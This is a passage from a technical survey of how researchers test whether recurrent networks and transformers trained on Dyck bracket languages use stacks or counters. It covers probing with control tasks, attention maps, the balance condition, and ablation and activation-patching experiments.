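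Suzgun and colleagues' networks used their memory and Hao and colleagues' did not, perhaps partly because the controllers differed in how much they could do alone. Hao and colleagues' LSTM closed every bracket correctly in training without a stack, so learning to use one would have helped little. Suzgun and colleagues trained on longer strings, and their LSTM without a stack got only about half of the Dyck-2 training strings right.

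Small details of the task also affect whether a network learns it. Most of the memory-augmented designs that Suzgun and colleagues tested often learned marked palindromes when the second half used different letters from the first. When both halves used the same letters, only 3 of 90 runs succeeded, although the same pushes and pops would have worked. Storing five numbers instead of one at each memory position solved the problem.

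Das and Mali (2024), in *Exploring Learnability in Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, cast further doubt on whether networks learn to control their stacks. They froze the weights that govern the memory and trained the rest of the network. On longer strings from context-sensitive languages, these networks kept close to 90 percent of their original performance, while fully trained ones lost up to 60 percent. The result may not carry over to Dyck languages, which are easier, but it shows that a network with a stack can generalize without having learned to operate it.

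Researchers have since built stacks into transformers. *Stack Attention* (2023) treats a differentiable stack as a kind of attention and needs no labels for the correct pushes and pops. In *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024), the attention weights fall on earlier input symbols and indicate where the top of the stack is, so one could compare them directly with the true stack top.

DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, tested whether adding a stack makes a transformer more likely to learn rules based on sentence structure. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two rules: move the main verb, or move the first verb. The rules produce different questions from sentences such as "my raven that doesn't sleep does change". One transformer had a nondeterministic stack, which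 tracks all possible runs of a pushdown automaton at once and weights each one. It produced the entire correct question 32 percent of the time, compared with a typical 0 percent in earlier work. On a task of changing verb tense, it still tended to follow the rule based on word order.

The stack replaced attention in only one of the transformer's five layers, so the other four could also have represented sentence structure. DuSell and Cotterell measured the model's outputs. Those measurements show that adding a stack changes what a transformer tends to learn, but they don't show that the stack holds a sentence's open phrases.

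The same problem affects larger models. *StackTrans* (2025) puts stacks between the layers of a language model with 360 million parameters, which outperformed several open models two to three times its size. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) lists this design as able to handle deterministic context-free languages, which include Dyck-k. That describes what the architecture can represent, and it would be true even if the model never popped anything from its stacks.

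## Reading stack contents from a network's activations

Researchers usually use a probe to look for a record of the open brackets in a network without a built-in memory. They train the network and freeze its weights. Then they run it on many strings, record its activations after each symbol, and train the probe to predict a quantity such as depth from those activations alone. They score the probe by its accuracy on strings left out of its training.

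A probe can help to identify a network's procedure only if different procedures would give the quantity different values.

### Two procedures for bracketed arithmetic

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema found such a quantity in arithmetic. Their expressions contain whole numbers, plus and minus signs, and brackets around every operation, as in `(5 − ((2 − 3) + 7))`, which equals −1. They describe two ways to evaluate an expression from left to right.

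The recursive strategy works out each bracketed part separately. At an opening bracket it pushes the result so far onto a stack and starts again from 0, and at a closing bracket it pops the earlier result and combines it with the new one. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total, and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It has to allow for minus signs outside the current brackets, so in this example it subtracts the 2 and adds the 3.

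| Just read | Recursive: current result | Recursive: results on the stack | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: signs on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(5` | 5 | 0 | 5 | + |
| `− ((` | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | +, −, − |
| `2` | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | +, −, − |
| `− 3` | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | +, −, − |
| `)` | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | +, − |
| `+ 7` | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | +, − |
| `)` | −1 | 0 | −1 | + |
| `)` | −1 | empty | −1 | empty |

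Both strategies give the right answer, but after the 3 the recursive strategy has a current result of −1 and the cumulative strategy has a total of 6. (The recursive strategy also keeps a stack of operators, which the table leaves out.)

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs with 15 hidden units each and examined the best one. They trained linear probes to predict each strategy's values from the hidden state. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. The two strategies often have the same value, as in the first and last rows of the table, so even a purely cumulative network could produce a positive correlation with the recursive values. The correlation of 0.52 therefore does not show that the GRU was partly recursive.

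The cumulative strategy did not fit perfectly either. The probes did well on expressions that nest to the left, such as `(((8 − 5) − 7) − 2)`, and badly on those that nest to the right, such as `(8 − (5 − (7 − 2)))`. The strategy predicts the opposite, because in right-nesting expressions no number follows a closing bracket, so it never requires the signs on its stack. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy.

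Their result is good evidence against a stack of intermediate results, but it does not rule out other kinds of stack. The cumulative strategy has to add the 2 in `(8 − ((5 − 7) − 2))` and subtract it in `(8 + ((5 − 7) − 2))`, so it must remember the sign outside the brackets. Hupkes and colleagues probed for the sign that currently applies and recovered it with 93 percent accuracy on the nine-number expressions, but they did not probe for the signs stored beneath it.

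### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well even if the network never calculates depth. If the activations preserve every input symbol, a powerful enough probe could learn to calculate depth from them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an LSTM language model, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

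| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 units could memorize nearly all the random labels. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Hewitt and Liang also applied a linear probe to a network with an untrained LSTM, and it still reached 96.3 percent. (Bracket depth, too, can be decodable from an untrained model.)

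*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity, arguing that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked like the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations cannot contain information about random labels. If the activations identify each word, they contain everything that determines its label.

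This kind of control would be almost useless for brackets. Dyck-1 has only two symbols, so a probe would have only two random labels to memorize.

### Depth and stack contents in an LSTM

Bhattamishra and colleagues probed one of their LSTMs trained on Dyck-2. Using the LSTM's memory cell, a network with one hidden layer of 32 units correctly predicted the depth at every position in 100 percent of new strings. The LSTM evidently kept an exact record of depth. But an LSTM that only counted brackets would give the same result, so this is not evidence that the LSTM remembered bracket types.

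Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore tried to recover the stack itself. They added ten linear classifiers to an LSTM, one for each of the top ten stack positions. Each classifier predicted whether its position held a round bracket, a square bracket or nothing. The classifiers could recover the stack elements on strings of 2 to 50 symbols with depth capped at ten, and also on strings of 52 to 150 symbols, which were longer than any in training.

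The difficulty is that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained the classifiers and the LSTM together. Training minimized

L = L(next symbols) + (1/20) × L(stack elements)

so the classifiers' errors also changed the LSTM's weights. This rewarded the LSTM for storing the stack in a form that a linear classifier could read, and may have put the information there. The experiment does show that an LSTM can maintain a readable stack on strings up to three times as long as those in training. We can't infer that an LSTM trained only to predict the next symbols would do so.

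A recurrent network that always closes brackets correctly needs a different hidden state for each possible stack, so its hidden state must record the whole stack in some form. That form determines what a linear probe can read. If the state has one slot for each open bracket, a linear probe could read every bracket. If the whole stack is packed into one number, as in the base-4 code that Bhattamishra and colleagues used in their theoretical construction, a linear probe could read the top bracket but not the one below it. Stacks with a round bracket second from the top have codes on both sides of some of the codes for stacks with a square bracket there, so no single threshold separates them.

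Probing a frozen network avoids the problem of joint training. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* trained its networks on Dyck-(30,5), froze them, and then trained linear probes to identify the open bracket at each position from the top of the stack. One test used strings of lengths seen in training but nested up to ten deep, with new probes trained on strings of that depth. The probes recovered open brackets much more reliably from the fast-slow network than from the comparison networks.

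This is better evidence than the jointly trained classifiers provide, because the probes could not change the network. The fast-slow network was trained on at most five open brackets at a time, yet its state held information about more than five. But each stack position had its own probe, so the result does not show that the network stores the sixth bracket by the same rule as the first.

### Depth in networks that only need to count

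Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, probed one-layer transformers trained on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They treat Shuffle-k as a task for k stacks, one for each bracket type, and trained a separate probe to predict the depth of each stack. For the control, they replaced the true depths with random ones. Singh lists some of the selectivities of their linear probes:

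| Language | Stack probed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 1 | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 1 | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | 1 | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 2 | 85.8% |

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that probes do better with more bracket types because each type's depth changes less often. Each type's depth also has a smaller range, since the strings have at most 50 symbols regardless of the number of types.

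These figures are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's. If the random labels do not follow any pattern, even a very powerful probe can't predict them on new strings. A low control score is then no assurance that the probe is too weak to calculate depth for itself. (This matters less for the linear probes in the table, which are weak anyway.)

Always guessing the most common depth would be a tougher baseline. In Shuffle-6, a string of 50 symbols has about four pairs of each type on average, so the depth for one type is usually between 0 and 4. The most common of these five values must occur at least 20 percent of the time, but a selectivity of 85.8 percent means the control probe scored at most 14.2 percent. So part of the selectivity probably reflects how predictable the depths are without any information from the network.

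Still, the probes are reasonable evidence that the transformers represent depth. It is much less clear that this amounts to a stack. Each "stack" holds only one type of bracket, so it is just a counter. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the depths can be understood as counter values, and they describe their results as a sign of "counter variables". A single stack that recorded the order of all the brackets, used in the normal way, would give wrong answers on Shuffle-2 because it would forbid `)` after `([`.

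Tiwari and colleagues also tested their method on a transformer whose algorithm they knew. They wrote a program for Dyck-1 in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, and used the Tracr compiler to turn it into network weights. The probes recovered depth, which confirms that the method can detect depth when a network computes it. But RASP has no push or pop operations, so the test also shows that a positive result does not require a stack.

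*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020), whose training set-up Tiwari and colleagues followed, gives more specific evidence that such transformers count. In transformers trained on Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-4, outputs of the attention layers correlated strongly with depth divided by the number of symbols read. Yao and colleagues' construction computes depth from the same ratio.

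A better way to find evidence of a stack in a transformer would be to use a language such as Dyck-2, where the order of open brackets matters, and probe for the brackets below the top of the stack. Finding them recorded at the current position would favour a stack over lookup by depth, which does not need them there. However, attention might copy them there even if the model uses lookup by depth.

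### Attribution and the choice of baseline

Feature attribution methods measure how much each input symbol contributes to a network's output. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested whether versions that measure the joint effect of two symbols could recover the matching pairs in Dyck-2. They trained a small LSTM to distinguish valid strings of up to 20 symbols from copies with one bracket changed, until it made no errors on the training or test strings.

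To measure a symbol's effect, most of these methods replace it with a neutral baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema tried several baselines, including a vector of zeros and a bracket of the other type. They then ranked all the other brackets in the string by how strongly each interacted with a given bracket. The score is 1 if the given bracket's partner always ranks first and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

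| Method | Zeros | Other bracket type | Symbols from valid strings | Symbols chosen to fit the rest of the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.956 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.989 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – |

Group Ablation replaces both symbols in a pair at once, while the Shapley Interaction Index averages the pair's joint effect over many combinations of the other symbols. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives of the output, and Archipelago keeps the pair and replaces the other symbols.

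All these scores describe the same LSTM. A poor match with the Dyck rules can therefore result from the method or the baseline, and is only weak evidence that a network has not learned the rules. The baseline of zeros may have scored badly because the LSTM never received such an input in training, and networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

Swapping bracket types works so well because a Dyck string stays valid if we swap the types of both brackets in a matched pair, but becomes invalid if we swap the types of any two brackets that are not partners. For example, changing the outer pair of `([])` gives the valid string `[[]]`, while changing the first two brackets gives the invalid string `[(])`. If a network classifies all these altered strings correctly, we can identify the pairs from its answers alone, whatever procedure it uses.

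The perfect scores still show that the LSTM learned something about nesting. Its accuracy alone does not show that it tracked order, because counters can reject every string with a single changed bracket. But a network that only counted would accept `[(])` as readily as `[[]]`, and attribution could not reliably pick out a bracket's partner. The scores do not show whether the LSTM used a stack, because the strings nested at most four deep and two bracket types allow only 31 stacks up to that depth.

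The best baseline also depends on the task. On palindromes, Group Ablation got a perfect score when the baseline used symbols from valid strings, and 0.980 when it swapped symbols. Jumelet and Zuidema also compared the interactions in a language model with grammatical links between words in English sentences, and there zeros were among the best baselines. When we don't know a network's rules, we can't easily tell which baseline to trust.

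### Information that a network may not use

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may never use that information. Suppose a network handles Shuffle-2 with one unit that counts open round brackets and another that counts open square ones. A linear probe could perfectly predict how many more round brackets than square ones are open by subtracting the second unit's value from the first's. Nothing in the task depends on this difference, and no part of the network needs to calculate it.

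A poor probe score also doesn't show that a network lacks the information, since the network may store it in a form the probe can't read. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, probes trained to predict depth gave poor estimates on strings that were longer or deeper than those in training, though they still tended to put the depths in the right order. The transformers' own accuracy on distant closing brackets stayed at 99.4 percent or higher, so they either had more precise information about depth than the probes could read or didn't need it. Probing alone can't show which, but removing the probes' depth directions had little effect on the transformers' answers.

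## Attention patterns and the many solutions to the same task

An attention map lists how much weight each position in a string gives to every position it can attend to. Researchers can read the map directly from a running transformer, without training a probe. In a transformer that matches brackets, they would naturally look for a head that attends to the top of the stack. Some trained transformers have such a head, but others match brackets well without one.

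### Attention on the top of the stack

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained transformers with two layers and four heads per layer to predict the set of legal next symbols. The training set had 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. One version of the transformer read a special starting symbol before each string, and the other did not. The table gives the percentage of longer strings on which every prediction was right:

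| Network | Dyck-2, 76–100 symbols | Dyck-2, 102–126 | Dyck-4, 76–100 | Dyck-4, 102–126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no starting symbol | 14.5 | under 1 | 42.9 | 9.1 |
| Transformer, starting symbol | 93.3 | 58.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, no starting symbol | 88.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| LSTM, starting symbol | 87.0 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 55.9 |

The starting symbol made an enormous difference to the transformer and slightly hurt the LSTM.

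To compare the transformers' attention with a stack, Ebrahimi and colleagues worked out which opening bracket would be on top of a recognizer's stack after each closing bracket. At the `]` in `([])`, the recognizer pops `[`, which leaves `(` on top, so the attention should go to `(`. They called a transformer compatible with a stack on a string if, at every closing bracket that doesn't empty the stack, at least one second-layer head gave its highest weight to the opening bracket on top.

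With the starting symbol, the transformer was compatible on all strings of the lengths seen in training and on a large share of longer ones. For lengths from 50 to 100, the correlation between compatibility and accuracy was about 0.9 or higher. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the network "performs computations similar to a stack automaton".

The attention falls on the positions a stack automaton would use, but lookup by depth, as in Yao and colleagues' construction, produces the same attention map without pushing or popping anything. The correlation between accuracy and compatibility across string lengths adds little evidence, because both fall as strings get longer, and any two quantities that do so will correlate.

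On Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 symbols, the transformer without a starting symbol had close to perfect accuracy but almost zero compatibility. One miss is enough to make a string incompatible, so some of its attention may still have gone to the stack top. Even so, it matched brackets at these lengths without depending on a head that reliably pointed at the right one.

The starting symbol may help partly because attention weights have to add up to one, so they must fall on some symbol even when no bracket is open. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' attention maps, the last bracket of a balanced string attends to the starting symbol, which therefore marks an empty stack.

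### Why a matched pair has to cancel

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked how much a transformer's attention patterns can vary if it must match brackets perfectly. They call a method myopic if it examines one part of a network, such as an attention map or a weight matrix, and ignores the rest.

Their main theorem is about two-layer transformers for Dyck-(k,m) with a "minimal" first layer. This layer's output vector for each bracket depends only on which bracket it is and the depth just after it, not on its position. The first layer has already computed the depth, and the theorem is about how the second layer uses it.

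Let e(x) be the first layer's vector for bracket x. The second layer uses a matrix W_Q to turn vectors into queries and a matrix W_K to turn them into keys. The score that bracket q gives to bracket x is

s(q, x) = e(x)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q e(q)

and the attention weight is proportional to exp(s(q, x)). Now let a be an opening bracket at depth d, and let b be its partner, which returns the depth to d − 1. Let q and r be any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. The balance condition is

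(e(a) − e(b))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(q) − e(r)) = 0

In terms of scores, this means s(q, a) − s(q, b) = s(r, a) − s(r, b). If one closing bracket gives three times as much weight to a as to b, every other closing bracket must too.

Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with a minimal first layer must satisfy this condition to make the best possible predictions at every length. The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for showing that a language is not regular by repeating part of a string.

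After the prefix `([]`, the next closing bracket must be `)`, and after `[[]` it must be `]`. Both prefixes end in `]` at depth 1, so their last positions have the same vector after the first layer, and only the second layer's attention can distinguish them.

Now put β copies of `()` in front of each prefix. This doesn't change the right answers. Before normalization, the attention output at the last position is proportional to u + βp, where u is the total from the starting symbol and the original brackets, and p is the amount that each new pair adds:

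p = exp(s(q, a)) v(a) + exp(s(q, b)) v(b)

Here v(a) and v(b) are the value vectors of the two brackets. In Wen and colleagues' transformer, layer normalization then rescales the output to a standard size, so only its direction matters. Unless p is zero, this direction approaches that of p as β grows. This happens for both prefixes, so the network eventually makes the same prediction for both, and at least one prediction is wrong. Therefore p must be zero, apart from any component that the normalization removes.

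For p to be zero, the two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the bracket with less attention must have the longer vector. The value vectors don't depend on which bracket is attending, so the ratio of the attention weights can't either, which is called the balance condition. Every matched pair cancels, so only the brackets still open contribute to the prediction.

Exact cancellation is necessary only if strings can be arbitrarily long. Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version for networks trained on finite samples, which requires the deviation from perfect balance to stay within a bound. Small deviations matter because they can add up. For example, if each matched pair leaves behind 2 percent of the strength of the useful signal, a string of 26 symbols has at most 13 pairs, which leave at most 26 percent. In a string of 500 symbols, 250 pairs could leave five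 times the strength of the signal. A network can therefore do well on short strings and fail on long ones while using the same procedure on both.

The condition restricts attention very little. From any given closing bracket, the opening brackets can have any scores, as long as each one's score differs from its partner's by a fixed amount. Under some further assumptions, Wen and colleagues also proved the converse, that a second layer satisfying the condition can be part of a network that solves the task.

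The theorem's converse fails for the standard GPT layer, which adds the attention output to the residual stream and then normalizes the sum. It presumably fails because the output left after cancellation shrinks as the string gets longer, while the residual vector it is added to does not. The theorem also doesn't cover Yao and colleagues' lookup network, because its second layer uses position to prefer the latest opening bracket at a given depth. A second layer without position information can't do this, so it has to cancel the closed brackets instead.

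### Matching brackets with uniform attention

The simplest way to satisfy the balance condition is to make all the scores equal. Each position then gives the same weight to itself and to everything before it. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with this uniform attention, a starting symbol and no position encodings can generate Dyck-(k,m) at any length. Its attention maps would be identical for any two strings of the same length.

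One way to do this is to give the second layer's value vectors a separate entry for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket adds 1 to its entry, and its partner subtracts 1 from the same entry. This is what happens on the prefix `([()]`:

| Symbol read | Depth afterwards | Change | Entries equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | +1 to round, depth 1 | round 1 |
| `[` | 2 | +1 to square, depth 2 | round 1, square 2 |
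| `(` | 3 | +1 to round, depth 3 | round 1, square 2, round 3 |
| `)` | 2 | −1 to round, depth 3 | round 1, square 2 |
| `]` | 1 | −1 to square, depth 2 | round 1 |

The only open bracket at the end is a round one at depth 1, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. Attention averages over the starting symbol and the five brackets rather than summing, so the entry is 1/6 instead of 1, but normalization can restore its size.

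These entries are counters. When depth is limited, a counter for each combination of bracket type and depth is enough, whereas one per type is not, because the depths record the order of the open brackets. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* proves a similar result for recognition, with a counting program whose size grows in proportion to km.

The last column of the table is a complete, ordered list of the open brackets. A probe of the second layer's attention output could recover every item on the stack, even though this network's attention map alone shows no sign of one. But the network adds up the whole string afresh at every position instead of pushing and popping.

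Uniform attention needs the starting symbol to measure depth. Without it, the average after `(` is the same as after `((`. If Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer without a starting symbol also relied on averages, this may be another reason it did so badly on long strings.

Training can find solutions that use uniform attention, at least for one bracket type. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* extracted a four-line program from a transformer trained on brackets nested at most four deep. The program averages evenly over the string, then compares the numbers of opening brackets, closing brackets and starting symbols. It allows another opening bracket only if the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by less than four times the number of starting symbols. There is always one starting symbol, so the difference must be less than four.

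Transformers trained with depth limits of 2 and 12 gave opening and closing brackets different amounts of attention, as the balance condition allows. Such a transformer could still be perfectly accurate on strings of up to 150 symbols, three times the training length. But these networks were trained on only one bracket type, so they never had to store the order of the brackets.

### What one weight matrix can reveal

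Wen and colleagues' next theorem concerns weights rather than attention. Given any transformer and a much larger one with random weights, the larger one can, with high probability, be pruned to closely approximate the smaller one just by setting some of its individual weights to zero. In the proof, four random layers are enough to approximate each layer of the smaller transformer.

Pruning the same random network in two ways can therefore give transformers that compute different functions but have identical entries in a chosen weight matrix. One might match brackets while the other always predicts `(`, and a researcher who saw only that matrix could not tell which was which.

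The theorem proves that no method can reliably identify a transformer's function from one matrix alone. This matters less in practice, because the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such pairs of networks, and researchers can usually inspect all the matrices. Uniform attention is a more troubling example because people draw conclusions from attention maps.

### Forty networks with different attention

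To find out what training actually produces, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. The networks reached at least 97 percent accuracy. Wen and colleagues then compared attention maps across 40 random initializations. Their measure of variation is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights in two maps, averaged over pairs of networks:

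| Attention maps compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Random maps | 2.85 |
| Trained transformers without position codes | 2.27 |
| Trained transformers with position codes | 2.20 |
| Trained transformers with a fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |

Networks that matched brackets about equally well had attention maps that differed almost as much as random ones. On unfinished strings, the variation was 14.51 and 11.92 for the fully trained transformers and 0.34 for those with a fixed first layer.

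The scores in the first three rows show that the trained networks did not settle on a single shared map, but they don't show that the networks' attention was close to random. If one network puts all of a position's attention on one bracket and another puts it all on a different one, that position alone adds 2 to the variation. Two sharply focused networks that disagreed at only two positions would score 4, well above the random maps, which differ little because their weights are spread out. The evidence that the attention was often not stack-like comes from the maps themselves, including those of networks with a minimal first layer, which Wen and colleagues describe as "diverse and non-stack-like".

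The theorem shows that transformers with a minimal first layer have great freedom in their second layers. But when Wen and colleagues fixed that first layer, the variation fell by about nine tenths (last row of the table). Most of the variation among the other networks therefore seems to come from differences in their first layers, or from how the two layers adapted to each other during training. The freedom the theorem describes may account for only a small part of it.

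Wen and colleagues also tested whether better balance helps with long strings. They added a term to the training objective, which they call a contrastive regularizer. It penalizes any difference between the network's output on a string and its output on the same string with some matched pairs added in front. The penalty would be zero for a perfectly balanced network, because the extra pairs would cancel.

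With the regularizer, the networks violated the balance condition less and were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, though Wen and colleagues report this result only in a plot. The improvement matches the prediction from the pumping argument, but the regularizer also makes the network process longer inputs during training, which might help for other reasons. On unfinished strings, the size of the violation did not predict how well the networks performed. The evidence that balance itself causes better generalization is therefore suggestive but not strong.

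Some trained transformers have very similar attention patterns. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, all but one put about 98 percent of their second-layer attention on the stack top. The exception reached similar accuracy with specialized attention in its first layer instead. The number of bracket types may help explain the contrast with Wen and colleagues' networks. Tracking every type and depth separately would take 8 counters in Dyck-(2,4) but 200 in Dyck-(20,10), and the transformers in *Dissociating Decodability* had at most 64 numbers in each vector. Attending to one bracket and copying its type requires far fewer numbers than keeping all those counters.

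### Whole circuits and unfamiliar strings

Wen and colleagues say that the results in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* are compatible with work on circuits, in which researchers trace how several parts of a network act together. The title is easy to misread as a claim that nobody can interpret transformers, but their own example supports the narrower claim. The uniform network's attention map is useless by itself, but its value vectors show that each opening bracket cancels its partner, and the procedure is fairly easy to work out from the two together.

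The results give a strong reason not to infer a stack from one attention map. A network that attends to the stack top may be looking up brackets by depth, and one whose map shows no visible structure may still keep a complete record of the open brackets elsewhere.

Attention maps can still help predict what a network will do. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found this with 270 small transformers. They trained the transformers to accept or reject strings of one bracket type, using only strings on which two rules agree. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below zero. Only the counting rule accepts `())(`, whose depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0.

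All 270 transformers learned the training task almost perfectly, but they differed in how they treated strings like `())(`. To predict which rule each one would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on ordinary strings. They searched for heads that consistently gave more attention either to the positions where the depth was below zero or to all the others. Transformers with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. This held within both the two-layer and the three-layer groups, so it was not just an effect of network size. One-layer transformers had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

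Li and colleagues then forced every head to attend uniformly. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, which fits Wen and colleagues' proof that bracket matching doesn't require structured attention. On the unfamiliar strings, the effect depended on the kind of head. Some heads always attended more to positions where the depth was below zero, and transformers with these heads followed the nesting rule less well after the change. Other heads attended more to those positions only if the string also ended below zero, and otherwise attended more to the remaining positions. The change made transformers with this second kind of head follow the nesting rule better.

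The second kind of head was therefore a good sign that a transformer had learned the nesting rule, even though the head interfered with applying that rule. Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour in this way is worthwhile in itself, whether or not the pattern is part of the mechanism. However, because one counter is enough for the nesting rule, these heads can help distinguish two ways of counting, but not a counter from a stack.

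## Removing or editing the supposed stack

Probes and attention maps describe a network as it normally runs. To test whether the network relies on what they reveal, researchers change something inside it during a run and check whether its answers change.

### Three interventions on one prefix

Suppose a two-layer transformer has read `([]`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

Direction ablation removes part of the vector at a position. If h is the vector and w is a direction of length 1, such as the one a linear probe uses to read depth, the edited vector is

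`h′ = h − α(w · h)w`

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component of h along w. If w · h was 2 after `([` and 1 after `([]`, it is now 0 after both, so the rest of the network can't use w to distinguish these depths. Researchers can remove several directions at once by subtracting the projection of h onto the subspace those directions span.

Attention knockout blocks one connection between positions. Suppose the second-layer head at `]` gives `(` a weight of 0.98 and the other two brackets 0.01 each. Setting the score of `(` to minus infinity, before the network converts scores into weights, reduces its weight to zero. The remaining weights must still add up to one, so `[` and `]` now get 0.5 each. The head stops passing on information from the round bracket, but it also passes on far more than usual about the square ones.

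Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a network into another. A researcher might run a network on `([]`, which must be closed with `)`, then run it on `{[]`, which must be closed with `}`, replacing the vector at `]` with the one from the first run. If the network then predicts `)`, the copied vector already contained the type of the bracket still open. If it still predicts `}`, either the type had not yet reached that position or a later layer overwrote it. Repeating this at successive layers shows where the type arrives.

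### Why random controls are needed

A fall in accuracy after an ablation may mean only that the network is sensitive to damage in general. Researchers therefore also remove the same number of random directions, or block a random connection, and compare the results. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) use this control on a pretrained language model in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

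The replacement value also matters. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between replacing an activation with zeros, with its average over other inputs, with its value on one other input, and with its value on a noisy version of the same input. In the example above, w · h equals the depth, so setting it to zero gives the network the value it normally has when no bracket is open. Any errors could then come from false information about depth rather than missing information.

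Even a large and specific effect can be hard to interpret. *SMolLM* (2026) studies small language models that write molecules as strings with brackets and run the same block of layers in several passes. In one model, removing a single attention head from the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points, and no other head had a comparable effect. Yet removing the entire first pass left bracket errors unchanged. The model evidently doesn't need that head's first-pass output to match brackets, but it makes more errors when the rest of the pass runs without it. In a smaller model, the effect was weaker and the most important head differed between training runs.

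### Blocking attention to the stack top

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval applied all three interventions to their two-layer, one-head transformers. They trained networks on Dyck-(20,10) and four more on harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and nesting depths of up to 18.

In these four, blocking second-layer attention to the stack top cut accuracy on distant closing brackets by 0.967 on average, where 1 would be a fall from perfect accuracy to zero. Blocking a random connection cut it by 0.014. Subtracting each network's loss from its original accuracy gives the accuracy that remained:

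| Language | Before knockout | After knockout | Guessing the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Accuracy fell almost exactly to the level of guessing, so the networks had no other copy of the bracket type that they could use.

The random control is a weaker test than the gap between 0.967 and 0.014 makes it appear. The stack top gets about 98 percent of the attention, so any other connection has about 2 percent at most, and blocking it should do little. The knockout does provide evidence that the network uses the information the head fetches, which an attention map alone doesn't establish. For example, Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy Dyck strings, and some of its heads attended mainly to closing brackets. This pattern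 looks meaningful but doesn't explain the copying, since each position already has its own symbol in the residual stream.

Sharma and colleagues used activation patching. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network no longer gave the original answer at the matching closing position, then copied vectors from the original run into the altered one. Copying the vector at the closing position restored almost no correct answers at any stage before second-layer attention, but restored all of them from that stage onwards.

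The perfect recovery was inevitable, as they point out, because no more information arrives from other positions after second-layer attention, so the same vector must produce the same answer. The failure before that stage, together with the knockout, indicates that the bracket's type reaches the closing position through second-layer attention. But the experiment can't show how the head finds the right bracket, because changing a bracket's type leaves every depth in the string unchanged.

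### Removing depth and distance

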